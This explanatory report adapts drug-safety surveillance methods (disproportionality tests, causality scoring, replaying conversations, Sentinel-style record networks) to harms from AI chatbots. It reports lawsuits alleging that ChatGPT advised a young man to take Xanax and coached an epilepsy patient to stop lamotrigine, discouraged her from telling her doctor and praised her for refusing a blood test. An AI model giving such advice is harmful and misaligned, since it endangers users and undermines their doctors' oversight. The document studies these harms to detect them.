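A harm may fall mainly on one group of users, such as teenagers or speakers of a particular language. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) develops a test that compares each group's share of reports with its share of users. For example, if teenagers make up 10% of users but account for 20% of reports, they have twice as many reports as expected from their share of users.

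Teenagers might report harms more readily than other users, so the test needs an assumption about reporting rates. A group's reporting rate is its number of reports divided by its number of true harms, and the test assumes that no group's rate is more than *b* times the average. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, then its risk of harm is at least β/*b* times the average. With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average. We cannot tell from the reports whether 1.25 is realistic. If teenagers are twice as likely as the average user to report a harm, the same data imply only that their risk is at least about 0.9 times the average, which is no evidence of higher risk.

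The test also lets analysts check the data after every report. With an ordinary test, repeated checks would eventually produce a false alarm by chance. One of the paper's methods avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and β is 1.75, so the limit for its share of reports is 17.5%. An imaginary gambler starts with €1 and bets that the true share is higher. With a moderate stake, each report from the group multiplies the money by about 1.41, and each report from anybody else multiplies it by about 0.91. If the true share is exactly 17.5%, the gains and losses balance on average, and the chance of the gambler ever reaching €290 is at most 1 in 290. An analyst who tests 29 groups this way, and flags any group whose gambler reaches €290, has at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

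Dai and colleagues replayed VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. With 29 groups and β = 2, the betting method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. This is impressive, but it partly reflects hindsight, because the researchers knew which condition to examine. In 2021, case reports from doctors would first have had to suggest myocarditis.

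They also simulated complaints about refused mortgages, using American data on 183,000 refusals and 115 groups. The harm was the refusal of applicants with low debts relative to their income. These applicants were the most likely to complain in one simulation and the least likely in another. With β = 1.2, the betting method needed an average of 638 reports in the first case and 403 in the second, and the groups it flagged first had average risks of 1.70 and 1.65 times the overall figure. With β = 1.8, it needed 16,425 and 4,629 reports. A higher β gives more convincing results but can greatly delay the alarm.

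The simulation also shows how far reporting can depart from the assumption. In the less favourable case, one group's ratio of reports to true harms was 2.7 times the average. The method still found groups at higher risk, but its mathematical guarantee now covered only each group's share of the reports, not harm itself.

The other requirement, knowing what share of users belongs to each group, may be harder to meet for AI. Providers know their users' countries and languages, and some know their ages, but they have little reliable information on ethnicity or income. Outsiders usually know none of this. To run the test, a regulator would first have to require providers to publish, or at least disclose to it, each group's share of their users.

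### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

People also describe problems without using a reporting form. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit between December 2022 and November 2025. The researchers used software to group the posts by topic, then measured how each topic's share changed. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and about emotional attachment to it both began to rise soon after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024.

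The researchers then tested whether anyone could have noticed this at the time. Their monitoring method checks the posts day by day, using only what was available by each date, and raises an alert when a chosen topic exceeds its past level by more than a set margin, here 5%. The earliest alert for therapy came on 29 October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the emotional effects of its product. Because the method compares a product with its own past, it can detect a change that affects every chatbot at once, which the PRR cannot.

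The alert depended on good categories. The software relearned its topics three times, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025, because the old ones no longer described new posts well. Tests that kept the topics from March 2023 never raised an alert about therapy, even though one of those topics already covered it. Hindsight also helped, because the researchers knew that therapy was worth following. They note that posts thanking ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, but that nobody would necessarily have seen gratitude as a warning.

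An alert of this kind shows a change in what people write about, which may not reflect harm. For example, a fifth of the posts about therapy told a personal story of ChatGPT's positive effects. Reddit's users are younger, more often male and better educated than the population, and people post what seems new or upsetting. A topic's share can also rise because other topics shrink. If beginners' questions fell from 30% to 15% of posts as ChatGPT became familiar, the shares of other topics would grow by about 21% on average, well above the 5% margin. The rise in posts about therapy was much too large to be explained this way, but smaller changes could be.

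Forum posts can still show that a use is important when it looks minor in a provider's logs. OpenAI researchers found that only about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or emotional matters. But in the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the complaints on the forum (406 of 1,332) involved emotional attachment or support.

### Comparing incidents between years

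Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to use public data to assess whether an identified harm is getting worse. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. The analyst then estimates the number of harms and the exposure for two periods, and uses the trends in harms and exposure to assign the harm to one of four categories.

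| Category | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Steady or rising | Rising | Investigate urgently and consider regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Steady or falling | Keep monitoring the safeguards |
| Concentrating | Falling | Steady or rising | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Steady or falling | Falling | Continue as before |

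If the data are too poor, the harm is "unclassifiable", and a regulator at least knows what information to ask for. The method tolerates some under-reporting for much the same reason as the ROR does. If a database records 2% of harms in both years, the 2% cancels when the analyst divides one year's count by the other's. But if journalists become more interested in the subject between the two years and the share rises to 4%, the count doubles even if the number of harms stays the same.

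Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm, of which they estimated that 2.4 million were harmful in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of conversations in which American users sought support on these subjects rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to 33%, which made the category "mitigating" even though the number of harmful conversations had grown by two-thirds. After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, they gave this category a weight of 59%, against 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

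The apparent improvement depends almost entirely on the failure rates OpenAI published for its own models. The researchers multiplied these rates by the number of conversations to calculate the number of harmful replies. Errors in the number of users therefore largely cancel out of the yearly share of harmful replies, but errors in the failure rates do not. The assumption that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT also became riskier as OpenAI's share of users fell. Independent tests of the main chatbots on the same difficult conversations would strengthen the result more than better user statistics would.

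The framework is designed for harms that someone has already named, and Mengesha and colleagues accept that it will not discover new ones. It also compares whole periods, so a fault that began with an update in March and disappeared in May would be averaged into the annual figure.

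## Judging whether the product caused the harm

A high PRR or a run of similar complaints gives a regulator a reason to investigate, but neither can show that a product injured anyone. Assessors therefore read the individual reports and use a structured method to judge how likely it is that the product caused each harm. Drug regulators call this causality assessment.

For the woman in Cork, an assessor would look at timing first. If her jaundice began before she took the first tablet, the antifungal cannot have caused it. Jaundice that began three weeks after the first tablet is plausible, because liver injury from medicines usually appears within days to a few months. The assessor would then look for other causes, such as viral hepatitis, gallstones, alcohol or another medicine.

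Changing the treatment can provide further evidence. In a dechallenge, the patient stops taking the drug to see whether the harm fades. Recovery makes the drug a more likely cause, although hepatitis A also clears up within weeks without any change of medicine. A dechallenge doesn't help if the harm is permanent or fatal. In a rechallenge, the patient takes the drug again, and a second bout of jaundice would be hard to dismiss as coincidence. Doctors rarely do this on purpose because the second reaction can be worse than the first. Many rechallenges happen by accident, for example when another doctor prescribes the same drug without knowing the patient's history.

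### Categories and scores

Many national centres sort cases into six categories defined by the WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which runs VigiBase.

| WHO-UMC category | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no disease or other drug can explain the event; plausible recovery after stopping; a specific, recognised kind of drug effect; recurrence on rechallenge, if needed |
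| Probable | Reasonable timing; other causes unlikely; reasonable recovery after stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but disease or another drug could also explain the event; information about stopping may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable, and other causes are plausible |
| Conditional | Essential information is missing, but somebody is obtaining or examining it |
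| Unassessable | Information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can complete or check it |

If the woman in Cork recovers after stopping the drug and tests rule out hepatitis and gallstones, her case counts as "probable". If nobody ran the tests, it counts only as "possible". The category therefore depends on how thoroughly her doctor investigated as well as on what the drug did.

In 1981 Claudio Naranjo, a pharmacologist in Toronto, and his colleagues published a questionnaire that turns the same evidence into a score. An answer of "unknown" always scores 0.

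| Question | Yes | No | Woman in Cork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve after stopping, or after an antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Could other causes alone have produced it? | −1 | +2 | +2 |
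| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Did the blood contain a toxic concentration of the drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it get worse with a higher dose, or better with a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted similarly to the same or a similar drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence, such as a blood test, confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |

A score of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The woman in Cork scores 7, or "probable". If a test had shown viral hepatitis, her points for the question on other causes would change from +2 to −1, and her score would fall to 4, or "possible". If the jaundice had returned on a second course of tablets, she would score 9, or "definite".

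Naranjo's team tested how often assessors agree by giving 63 cases to two doctors and four pharmacists. Using only the category definitions, pairs of assessors chose the same category in 38% to 63% of cases. With the questionnaire, they did so in 83% to 92%. Some of this agreement is due to chance, so researchers also calculate kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two assessors each call 60% of cases "possible" and 40% "probable", they will agree on 52% by chance. If they agree on 70%, kappa is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. In the Naranjo test, kappa was 0.21 to 0.40 with the definitions alone and 0.69 to 0.86 with the questionnaire. When five French experts later judged 150 pairs of drugs and events without a questionnaire, their kappa was about 0.2.

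Assessors may agree more often without being right more often, and there is seldom an independent way to find out what caused one patient's illness. If they all score missing information as 0, they may agree on a rating of "possible" because they know so little.

### Replaying the conversation

Judging whether an AI model caused harm means asking whether the model produced the harmful output and whether that output contributed to the harm. An authentic log of the conversation usually settles the first question. Investigators can also replay the conversation many times on the same version of the model to learn how often it gives a similar answer.

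Suppose investigators restore everything the assistant used to answer the man in Ghent on 3 March: the model version, the system prompt, the failed search and the saved note about his morning tablets. They generate the answer 50 times, and 14 of the answers recommend taking methotrexate every day. On the later version of the model, the same messages produce that advice once in 50 replays. If both versions were equally prone to the error, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 2,000 comparisons. The rates are still rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 42% for the old version and 0.4% to 10% for the new one.

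A replay resembles a rechallenge, in which a patient takes the suspected drug again, except that it hurts nobody. By the rule of three, finding no harmful answers in 50 replays is still compatible with a true rate of 6%, so it does not disprove an authentic log of a harmful answer. At least two reviewers should independently judge which answers are harmful, without knowing which version wrote each one, and publish their kappa, a measure of agreement.

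Balendran and colleagues recommend such reproducibility tests for medical AI, to find the exact conditions under which an error occurs and then vary them to look for similar errors. They also recommend ablation studies, which test what each part of the system contributes. In a hospital, possible causes include the scanner, the software that prepares its images, biases in the training data and how a person interpreted the result. In the Ghent case, investigators could change one part at a time, with results such as these.

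| Set-up (invented figures) | Replays that advise daily tablets, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| As on 3 March | 14 |
| Without the instruction to keep answers short | 12 |
| Without the saved note about morning tablets | 3 |
| With a successful search of the medicines pages | 2 |

The instruction to be brief made little or no difference. Removing the note cut the errors by 11, and repairing the search cut them by 12. These reductions add up to more than 14 because most of the errors happened only when the note was present and the search failed. Nobody could sensibly assign each part a percentage of the blame, but the insurer runs the search and would know that repairing it prevents most of the errors.

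These tests work only if investigators can rebuild the set-up. Balendran and colleagues point out that automatic logs may record each step the software took but omit the conditions in which an error occurred, which makes the error hard to reproduce. If the logs are gone, the daughter's exported transcript preserves the messages but probably not the system prompt or the search result. If the provider has retired the version she used, investigators can test only its successor. In the Ghent case, they would get one bad answer in 50 from the successor and might wrongly conclude that the daughter had misread the conversation.

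ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death* reports on parents who allege that ChatGPT advised their 19-year-old son, Sam Nelson, to take the sedative Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal supplement. According to LegalReader, the family wants GPT-4o, the model he used, permanently destroyed. That would prevent anyone from using it again, but it would also prevent investigators from replaying his conversations. A provider can instead withdraw a version from its products and keep a copy. European drug makers have to keep samples of every batch for at least a year after its expiry date. Regulators could similarly require AI providers to store retired versions, with their system prompts, for several years.

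### Whether the advice changed what the person did

Investigators can't observe what the man in Ghent would have done on 3 March if the assistant had given him the correct answer, so they have to reconstruct his decision from other evidence. If he had already filled a pill box with a tablet for each day before he asked, the assistant probably confirmed a mistake he had already made. If he had written "weekly" on his calendar and crossed it out that evening, the answer probably changed his mind.

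Experiments with other people can help a little. Researchers could randomly show volunteers either the faulty or the correct answer and ask how they would take the tablets. The difference between the groups would show how persuasive the faulty answer is on average, but not whether it persuaded the patient. Volunteers with no prescription also have less reason to check the answer.

### The lawsuit over an epilepsy patient's death

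On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Wan had had epilepsy since her youth and near-daily seizures from about 2021. *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's account of a New York Times investigation, reports that rising doses of a newer drug had cut her seizures to a few a month. But Wan feared that her medication slowed her speech. Amazon was laying her off, and she needed a new job by mid-February to stay in the United States.

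EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) gives the fullest account of her parents' allegations. They allege that a GPT-4o plan starting on 16 January took her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 mg to zero over about 25 days. They also allege that ChatGPT advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan at an appointment on 29 January, and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) adds the allegation that ChatGPT later sped up the reductions. The parents accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* also reports, and claim that the reduction contributed to her death. No court has ruled on these allegations.

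The New York Times obtained the chat log, which has more than 270,000 messages over three years. According to 凤凰网's *亚马逊前华人女工程师疑按照ChatGPT指示，自行减少抗癫痫药物后猝死* (2026), Wan first asked about a cut to 300 mg, and ChatGPT drew up schedules for lower doses as she asked more questions. She expressed worry about the reduction at least 158 times. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that she consult a professional, but often did not, even when she described alarming symptoms. The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), which republishes the New York Times article, opens with Wan falling silent during a phone call with her father in early February. She may have had a seizure. When she later asked whether to go back on the drug, ChatGPT told her to stay off it.

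The King County medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). This term covers a sudden death in a person with epilepsy for which an examination finds no other cause, whether or not there are signs of a seizure. Harrison Dupré's statement that Wan died of a seizure therefore goes further than the finding. The ruling also does not establish the parents' claim that the reduced dose caused the death. They cite a lamotrigine level after death of 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, below the laboratory range of 3 to 14.

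OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version that was no longer available. He said newer models were better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention, and that ChatGPT was no substitute for medical care. In the remarks these outlets quote, he neither accepted nor disputed that the advice contributed to her death.

On the public evidence, "possible" is the best WHO-UMC category for a link between the advice and the death. The timing fits, since the plan would have brought her dose to zero around 10 February and she died on or about 12 February. But people with severe epilepsy can die of SUDEP even when they take their drugs as prescribed, so the disease could also explain her death. An assessor might instead choose "conditional", because the court case may produce more evidence. It is unclear whether "possible"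 would meet the Code of Practice's threshold of "reasonable likelihood".

The FDA's label for the drug advises reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, and the alleged plan took about 25 days, so the speed of the reduction is a weaker argument than it first seems. Nicholas Poolos, Wan's neurologist, objected to the reduction itself. He told the New York Times that, given her history, he would not have considered it.

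| Missing fact | Would strengthen the link if | Would weaken it if |
|---|---|---|
| Record of her seizures from December to February | They increased as the dose fell | They were no more frequent than before |
| The doses she actually took | Her remaining tablets match the schedule | She had begun skipping doses before she asked |
| Other medicines, alcohol and sleep | Nothing else had changed | She had just changed another medicine |
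| Full post-mortem report | It makes heart disease and poisoning unlikely | It reveals another possible cause |
| Who first proposed a dose of zero | ChatGPT did | Wan did, having already decided |

If the answers in the middle column were all true, "probable" would be reasonable. A strict assessor might still object that "probable" requires improvement after the suspected cause stops, which a death rules out. But if Wan had gone back on lamotrigine after the phone call and her seizures had then become less frequent, assessors could have counted that earlier improvement as a dechallenge of the reduction.

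The best evidence that the advice affected her decision is that when she asked about going back on the drug, which was the safer course, ChatGPT told her to do the opposite. But she also had strong reasons of her own to want a lower dose.

Investigators could replay that exchange if OpenAI kept a copy of the version she used. The company withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, a day after the estimated date of her death. Her parents allege that the safeguards are weaker in Chinese, the language she wrote in, than in English, so investigators could also translate her messages and compare the answers. But replaying one answer would not reproduce the whole exchange. 凤凰网 describes hours of conversation in which ChatGPT at first suggested that she consult a doctor and later praised her for managing her own dose. If a replay changes an early answer, Wan's next message no longer fits. Investigators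 would have to cut off the real conversation at several points and regenerate only the next answer at each, to see where dangerous replies become common.

### Evidence from clinicians

Drug safety specialists have begun to publish on such harms. Barus, de Canecaude and colleagues, who work at five French pharmacovigilance centres, published *When generative AI goes off the rails and leads to adverse drug reactions* in the journal *Therapies* in 2026. Staff at such centres can ask the treating doctor for test results and for the outcome after the patient stopped the drug, and they are not seeking damages. A case assessed there will usually have better medical evidence than one known mainly from a lawsuit. But the centres have no automatic access to an AI provider's logs, and the usual causality methods assess only whether the drug caused the reaction, so someone still has to judge whether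 the AI system led the patient to take it.

A case that doctors in Seattle published in 2025 shows the difference. A 60-year-old man had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT, and he arrived at hospital with paranoia and then developed hallucinations. His blood bromide level was very high and he recovered with treatment, which is strong evidence that bromide had made him ill. But the doctors could not see his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question, its answer mentioned bromide, which makes his account more credible but does not establish what he had read. Wan's case has a full record of the advice but more doubt about the medical cause.

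### From one case to many

A few individual cases are enough to show that a product caused the harm, such as a severe allergic reaction within minutes of an injection. Most are not, because coincidences are common when many people use a product. Sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP) kills about 1 in 1,000 people with epilepsy each year. If 100,000 people with epilepsy asked a chatbot about their medicines, about two a week would die of SUDEP even if every answer were perfect.

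In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for deciding whether an association across many people is causal. He asked how strong the association is, whether different researchers find it in different places, whether the cause is tied to one particular harm, whether it comes before the harm, and whether more exposure brings more harm. He also asked whether a plausible mechanism exists, whether the idea fits what else is known about the disease, whether removing the cause reduces the harm, and whether similar causes have similar effects. The cause must come before the harm, but the other eight considerations are not indispensable, and the list is not a checklist to score.

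Some of these considerations are easier to examine for AI than for drugs. Investigators can experiment on the model through replays, and the provider can measure exposure by counting each person's messages. Consistency is harder to establish. Ten incident records from the same newspaper story count as one observation, and cases from several lawsuits may resemble each other because the same lawyers selected them. Exposure and harm may also rise together only because people who are getting worse write more messages.

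### When illness leads people to the product

Critics of such lawsuits can object that distressed people seek out chatbots, so their distress explains both the heavy use and the harm. Court documents give this objection some support. Fortune (2025) describes a suit about a man who, according to the suit itself, was "already mentally unstable" when he encountered ChatGPT, but it also mentions seven suits alleging harm to people with no earlier mental health problems.

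Drug researchers call this problem confounding by indication, in which the reason for taking a drug is itself a cause of the harm. It can produce a large association even when the drug does no harm. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 adults are in severe distress, and half of them use a chatbot heavily, compared with a tenth of the rest. Suppose also that chatbot use has no effect on hospital admissions for a crisis, which happen to 2% of the distressed and 0.1% of the others in a year. The 14,000 heavy users then have 109 admissions, or 0.78%, and the other 86,000 people have 181, or 0.21%, so heavy users have 3.7 times the risk.

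The objection that a drug's users were already sicker can also be wrong. Asthma deaths in New Zealand rose after the inhaled drug fenoterol came into use in 1976, and a 1989 study found that patients who died were more likely to have used it. Critics replied that doctors gave fenoterol to the sickest patients. But the association became stronger when researchers compared only patients with severe asthma, and deaths fell after the authorities restricted the drug.

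Prior illness is also sometimes part of how a product does harm. Wan's epilepsy was a reason to ask about lamotrigine, and it also made stopping the drug dangerous. A medicine that injures only people with weak kidneys still injures them, and a chatbot that gives dangerous answers mainly to people in distress has a fault that its provider can correct. Replays can detect this fault regardless of why people came to the chatbot, because they hold the user's messages constant. Confounding affects only judgments about whether the answers then made people worse.

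Drug researchers reduce confounding by indication through the choice of comparison:

- **People with the same need.** Researchers compare patients starting one drug with patients starting another for the same illness. For AI, they could compare people who start using two different chatbots for emotional support. The result shows which is worse, but if both are equally harmful it shows no difference.
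- **The same person at different times.** Researchers compare each patient's periods on and off a drug, so a lifelong illness cancels out. A temporary crisis does not cancel out, because it can increase both chatbot use and the risk of harm. If the harm was already becoming more common in the weeks before heavy use began, the use probably did not start it.
- **Groups formed by chance.** A provider that tests two versions on random groups of users will have about the same share of distressed people in each. If one group then suffers more harm, prior illness is an unlikely explanation.

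A randomized comparison gives the most reliable answer, and AI providers already run such tests to choose between versions of a product. Providers usually measure only what happens inside the product, such as ratings or time spent, so they would also have to ask users in both groups about their health or, with users' consent, link to their medical records.

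## Measuring harm through active surveillance

Once assessors accept that a product can cause a harm, a regulator still needs to know how often it does. That requires counting both the harms and the exposure, and spontaneous reports supply neither count reliably. Active surveillance means searching for harms in the records of a defined population instead of waiting for reports. The United States built its largest system for this after the painkiller rofecoxib was withdrawn.

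### Rofecoxib and the problem of common harms

Merck began selling the arthritis drug rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999 as easier on the stomach than older painkillers. More than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

A doctor might have 50 older patients on the drug. If 1% of such patients have a heart attack in an ordinary year and the drug doubles that risk, the doctor sees one heart attack a year instead of one every two years. Nobody could notice that difference, and few doctors would report a heart attack in a 70-year-old smoker as a side effect. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* lists common events among the harms that spontaneous reports detect poorly.

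 Disproportionality helps little here, since heart attacks already make up a fair share of the reports on medicines for older people.

Clinical trials gave earlier warnings. By November 1999, according to *Don't sell out safety*, 79 patients on rofecoxib in one trial had died or developed serious heart problems, compared with 41 on the older painkiller naproxen. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that the heart attack rates the FDA received in June 2000 were 0.5% for rofecoxib and 0.1% for naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. For that to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Rofecoxib's label carried a warning from April 2002, but the drug stayed on sale until a second trial compared it with a placebo, which could not have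 protected the heart.

Health records could have settled sooner whether rofecoxib (Vioxx) raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, led a study of 1.39 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer and hospital group. Of these patients, 26,748 had taken rofecoxib. High doses tripled the risk of heart attacks and sudden cardiac death, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Graham had these results only weeks before the drug's withdrawal, when it had been on sale for five years.

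Estimates of the total damage vary widely. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham told a Senate committee that an FDA report estimated nearly 28,000 excess heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. Using the risks from Merck's trials, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000 American cases, 30–40% of them probably fatal. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that Graham's superior at the FDA disputed these estimates at the hearing. Multiplying 80 million users worldwide by the placebo trial's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients gives 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events, but this is probably much too high because many people took the drug briefly for acute pain. Each estimate is an exposure multiplied by an excess risk, so critics can examine both numbers.

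Congress responded in 2007 with a law requiring the FDA to develop a national system for finding drug risks in health care data. The agency launched the Sentinel Initiative the following year, according to *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*.

### Querying records without pooling them

Patient records in Sentinel stay with the insurers and health systems that collected them, rather than in a central store. Each partner keeps a copy of its data in the same format, so "date dispensed" means the same thing everywhere. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre writes a program and sends it to the partners. They run it behind their own firewalls and return totals.

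The program might look for people who started the antifungal that the woman in Cork took, follow them for 90 days and count new diagnoses of liver injury. It would do the same for people who started an older antifungal.

| Partner (invented figures) | New drug: users | Liver injuries | Older drug: users | Liver injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer A | 40,000 | 14 | 60,000 | 9 |
| Insurer B | 25,000 | 7 | 50,000 | 8 |
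| Hospital group C | 15,000 | 7 | 40,000 | 6 |
| Total | 80,000 | 28 | 150,000 | 23 |

The injury rate is 3.5 per 10,000 users for the new drug and 1.5 per 10,000 for the other group, so the new drug is associated with about two extra injuries per 10,000 users. No partner had enough cases to be sure of this difference alone, and each kept its patients' records on its own site. The program can also match the two groups on age, sex and earlier illness before it counts injuries.

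The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up in 1990, works on the same principle with a small number of health care organisations. It covers far fewer people than Sentinel, but its partners have detailed vaccination records and update their data weekly. The European Medicines Agency started DARWIN EU in 2022 with partners that hold hospital and general practice records and disease registers on well over 100 million patients. The agency uses the network partly to measure background rates, meaning how often a disease occurs in people who do not use the product.

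All three networks depend on records made for other purposes. A billing code for liver injury may mean only that a doctor ordered a test to rule it out, so analysts ask partners to check a sample of cases against the full medical notes. Insurers' files don't include painkillers bought without a prescription and usually don't include smoking, both of which would have mattered in a study of rofecoxib.

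### Checking the data every week

Regulators monitoring a new vaccine want to check the data as they arrive. Like the betting method for finding harmed groups, sequential monitoring allows repeated checks. It does this by setting a stricter threshold than an ordinary test.

Analysts first calculate the number of cases they would expect without any effect of the vaccine, *m*. If the background rate is 4 cases per million people in three weeks, then a million vaccinated people should have 4 cases in the three weeks after their dose. The analysts then count the actual cases, *c*, and whenever *c* is above *m* they calculate the log-likelihood ratio:

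LLR = *c* ln(*c*/*m*) − (*c* − *m*)

With 10 observed and 4 expected cases, the log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is 10 × 0.916 − 6, or 3.2. The LLR is the natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, so this value means that 10 cases are about 24 times as probable if the true risk is 2.5 times the background rate as they are if the vaccine has no effect.

The analysts compare the LLR with a critical value, which they set in advance based on the chance of a false alarm they will accept and how long they plan to watch. If they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period and plan to stop when they would have expected 10 cases, the critical value is about 3.5.

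| Week (invented figures) | Expected so far | Observed so far | LLR | Above 3.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.4 | No |
| 4 | 2.0 | 5 | 1.6 | No |
| 6 | 3.0 | 7 | 1.9 | No |
| 8 | 4.0 | 10 | 3.2 | No |
| 9 | 4.5 | 12 | 4.3 | Yes |

An ordinary one-sided test would have raised the alarm in week 6, because 7 or more cases occur by chance only about 3% of the time when 3 are expected. The sequential method takes three weeks longer here, but it puts a known limit on false alarms.

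The formula also shows why common harms like rofecoxib's, which are so hard to see in reports, are the easiest to detect in records. If a drug doubles a risk, *c* is about 2*m* and the LLR is about 0.39*m*, which reaches 3.6 when *m* is a little over 9. If the background rate of heart attacks is 1% a year, a network can reach that *m* by following fewer than 1,000 patients for a year. For a disease that strikes 1 person in 100,000 a year, it would need more than 900,000.

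This holds only if *m* is right. Confounding by indication can make *m* too low, so a harmless drug sets off the alarm. An alarm is therefore a reason to look at the cases and try other comparison groups.

### Myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination

Investigators used both reports and records to search for myocarditis. In early 2021, doctors in Israel and the American armed forces began to see young men with chest pain a few days after an mRNA vaccine, usually after the second dose. American military doctors later described 23 such patients, with a median age of 25. By late April, Israel's health ministry was examining 62 cases among more than five million vaccinated people.

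On 27 April the CDC's director said the agency had deliberately looked for a signal in more than 200 million doses and had not seen one. Five weeks earlier, VAERS already had enough reports for the betting method of Dai, Gradu and colleagues to flag men aged 18 to 29, if anyone had been running it on this condition. Most people vaccinated by then were older, and a cluster in young men is easy to miss in a total for all ages.

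VAERS became much more informative once officials knew what to look for. CDC staff and outside specialists checked the reports against a case definition. They could calculate rates because the United States recorded vaccine doses by age and sex, which it does for few medicines. For the Pfizer vaccine, confirmed reports of myocarditis within a week of the second dose were about 106 per million doses in boys aged 16 and 17, 71 in boys aged 12 to 15, 52 in men aged 18 to 24, and 11 in girls aged 16 and 17. One or two cases per million would have occurred in an average week without vaccination.

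The records showed a similar pattern, but only after analysts narrowed the age group and the period. The Vaccine Safety Datalink's planned analysis compared the first three weeks after a dose with the following three weeks, for all ages together. It had produced no signal for myocarditis by late June 2021. Guided by doctors' case reports, analysts looked at people aged 12 to 39 in the first week alone. The rate was about ten times that of the comparison period, or roughly 6 extra cases per million doses. A sequential test can run for months without a signal if the group is too broad or the period too long.

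The share of myocarditis cases reported seems to have been unusually high. Records from Israel's largest health care organisation show about 107 cases per million vaccinated men aged 16 to 29, roughly twice the VAERS rate for American men aged 18 to 24. The age groups and definitions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that VAERS received perhaps half the cases. For most drug reactions, the share reported is closer to 6%. Publicity, and rules requiring vaccinators to report serious events, probably account for much of the difference.

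### What AI providers can count

A provider that hosts its own model can measure nearly all use from its logs. The FDA could not do this for drugs in 1999. But the provider seldom learns what happened to users afterwards, and outsiders have neither the logs nor information about outcomes. Dai and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that forum posts about using ChatGPT for therapy cannot establish how common such use is without the company's own data.

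*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic uses to count what people do with Claude. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Software groups similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private information. Analysts see only the summaries and the counts. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which is cheap enough to do routinely.

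In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category. That is accurate enough to identify common uses, such as web and app development, which Anthropic found made up more than a tenth of use in a sample of a million real conversations, but not to measure a rare harm. If 600 of every 10,000 conversations are put in the wrong category, a category that should contain only one may consist mostly of conversations that belong elsewhere.

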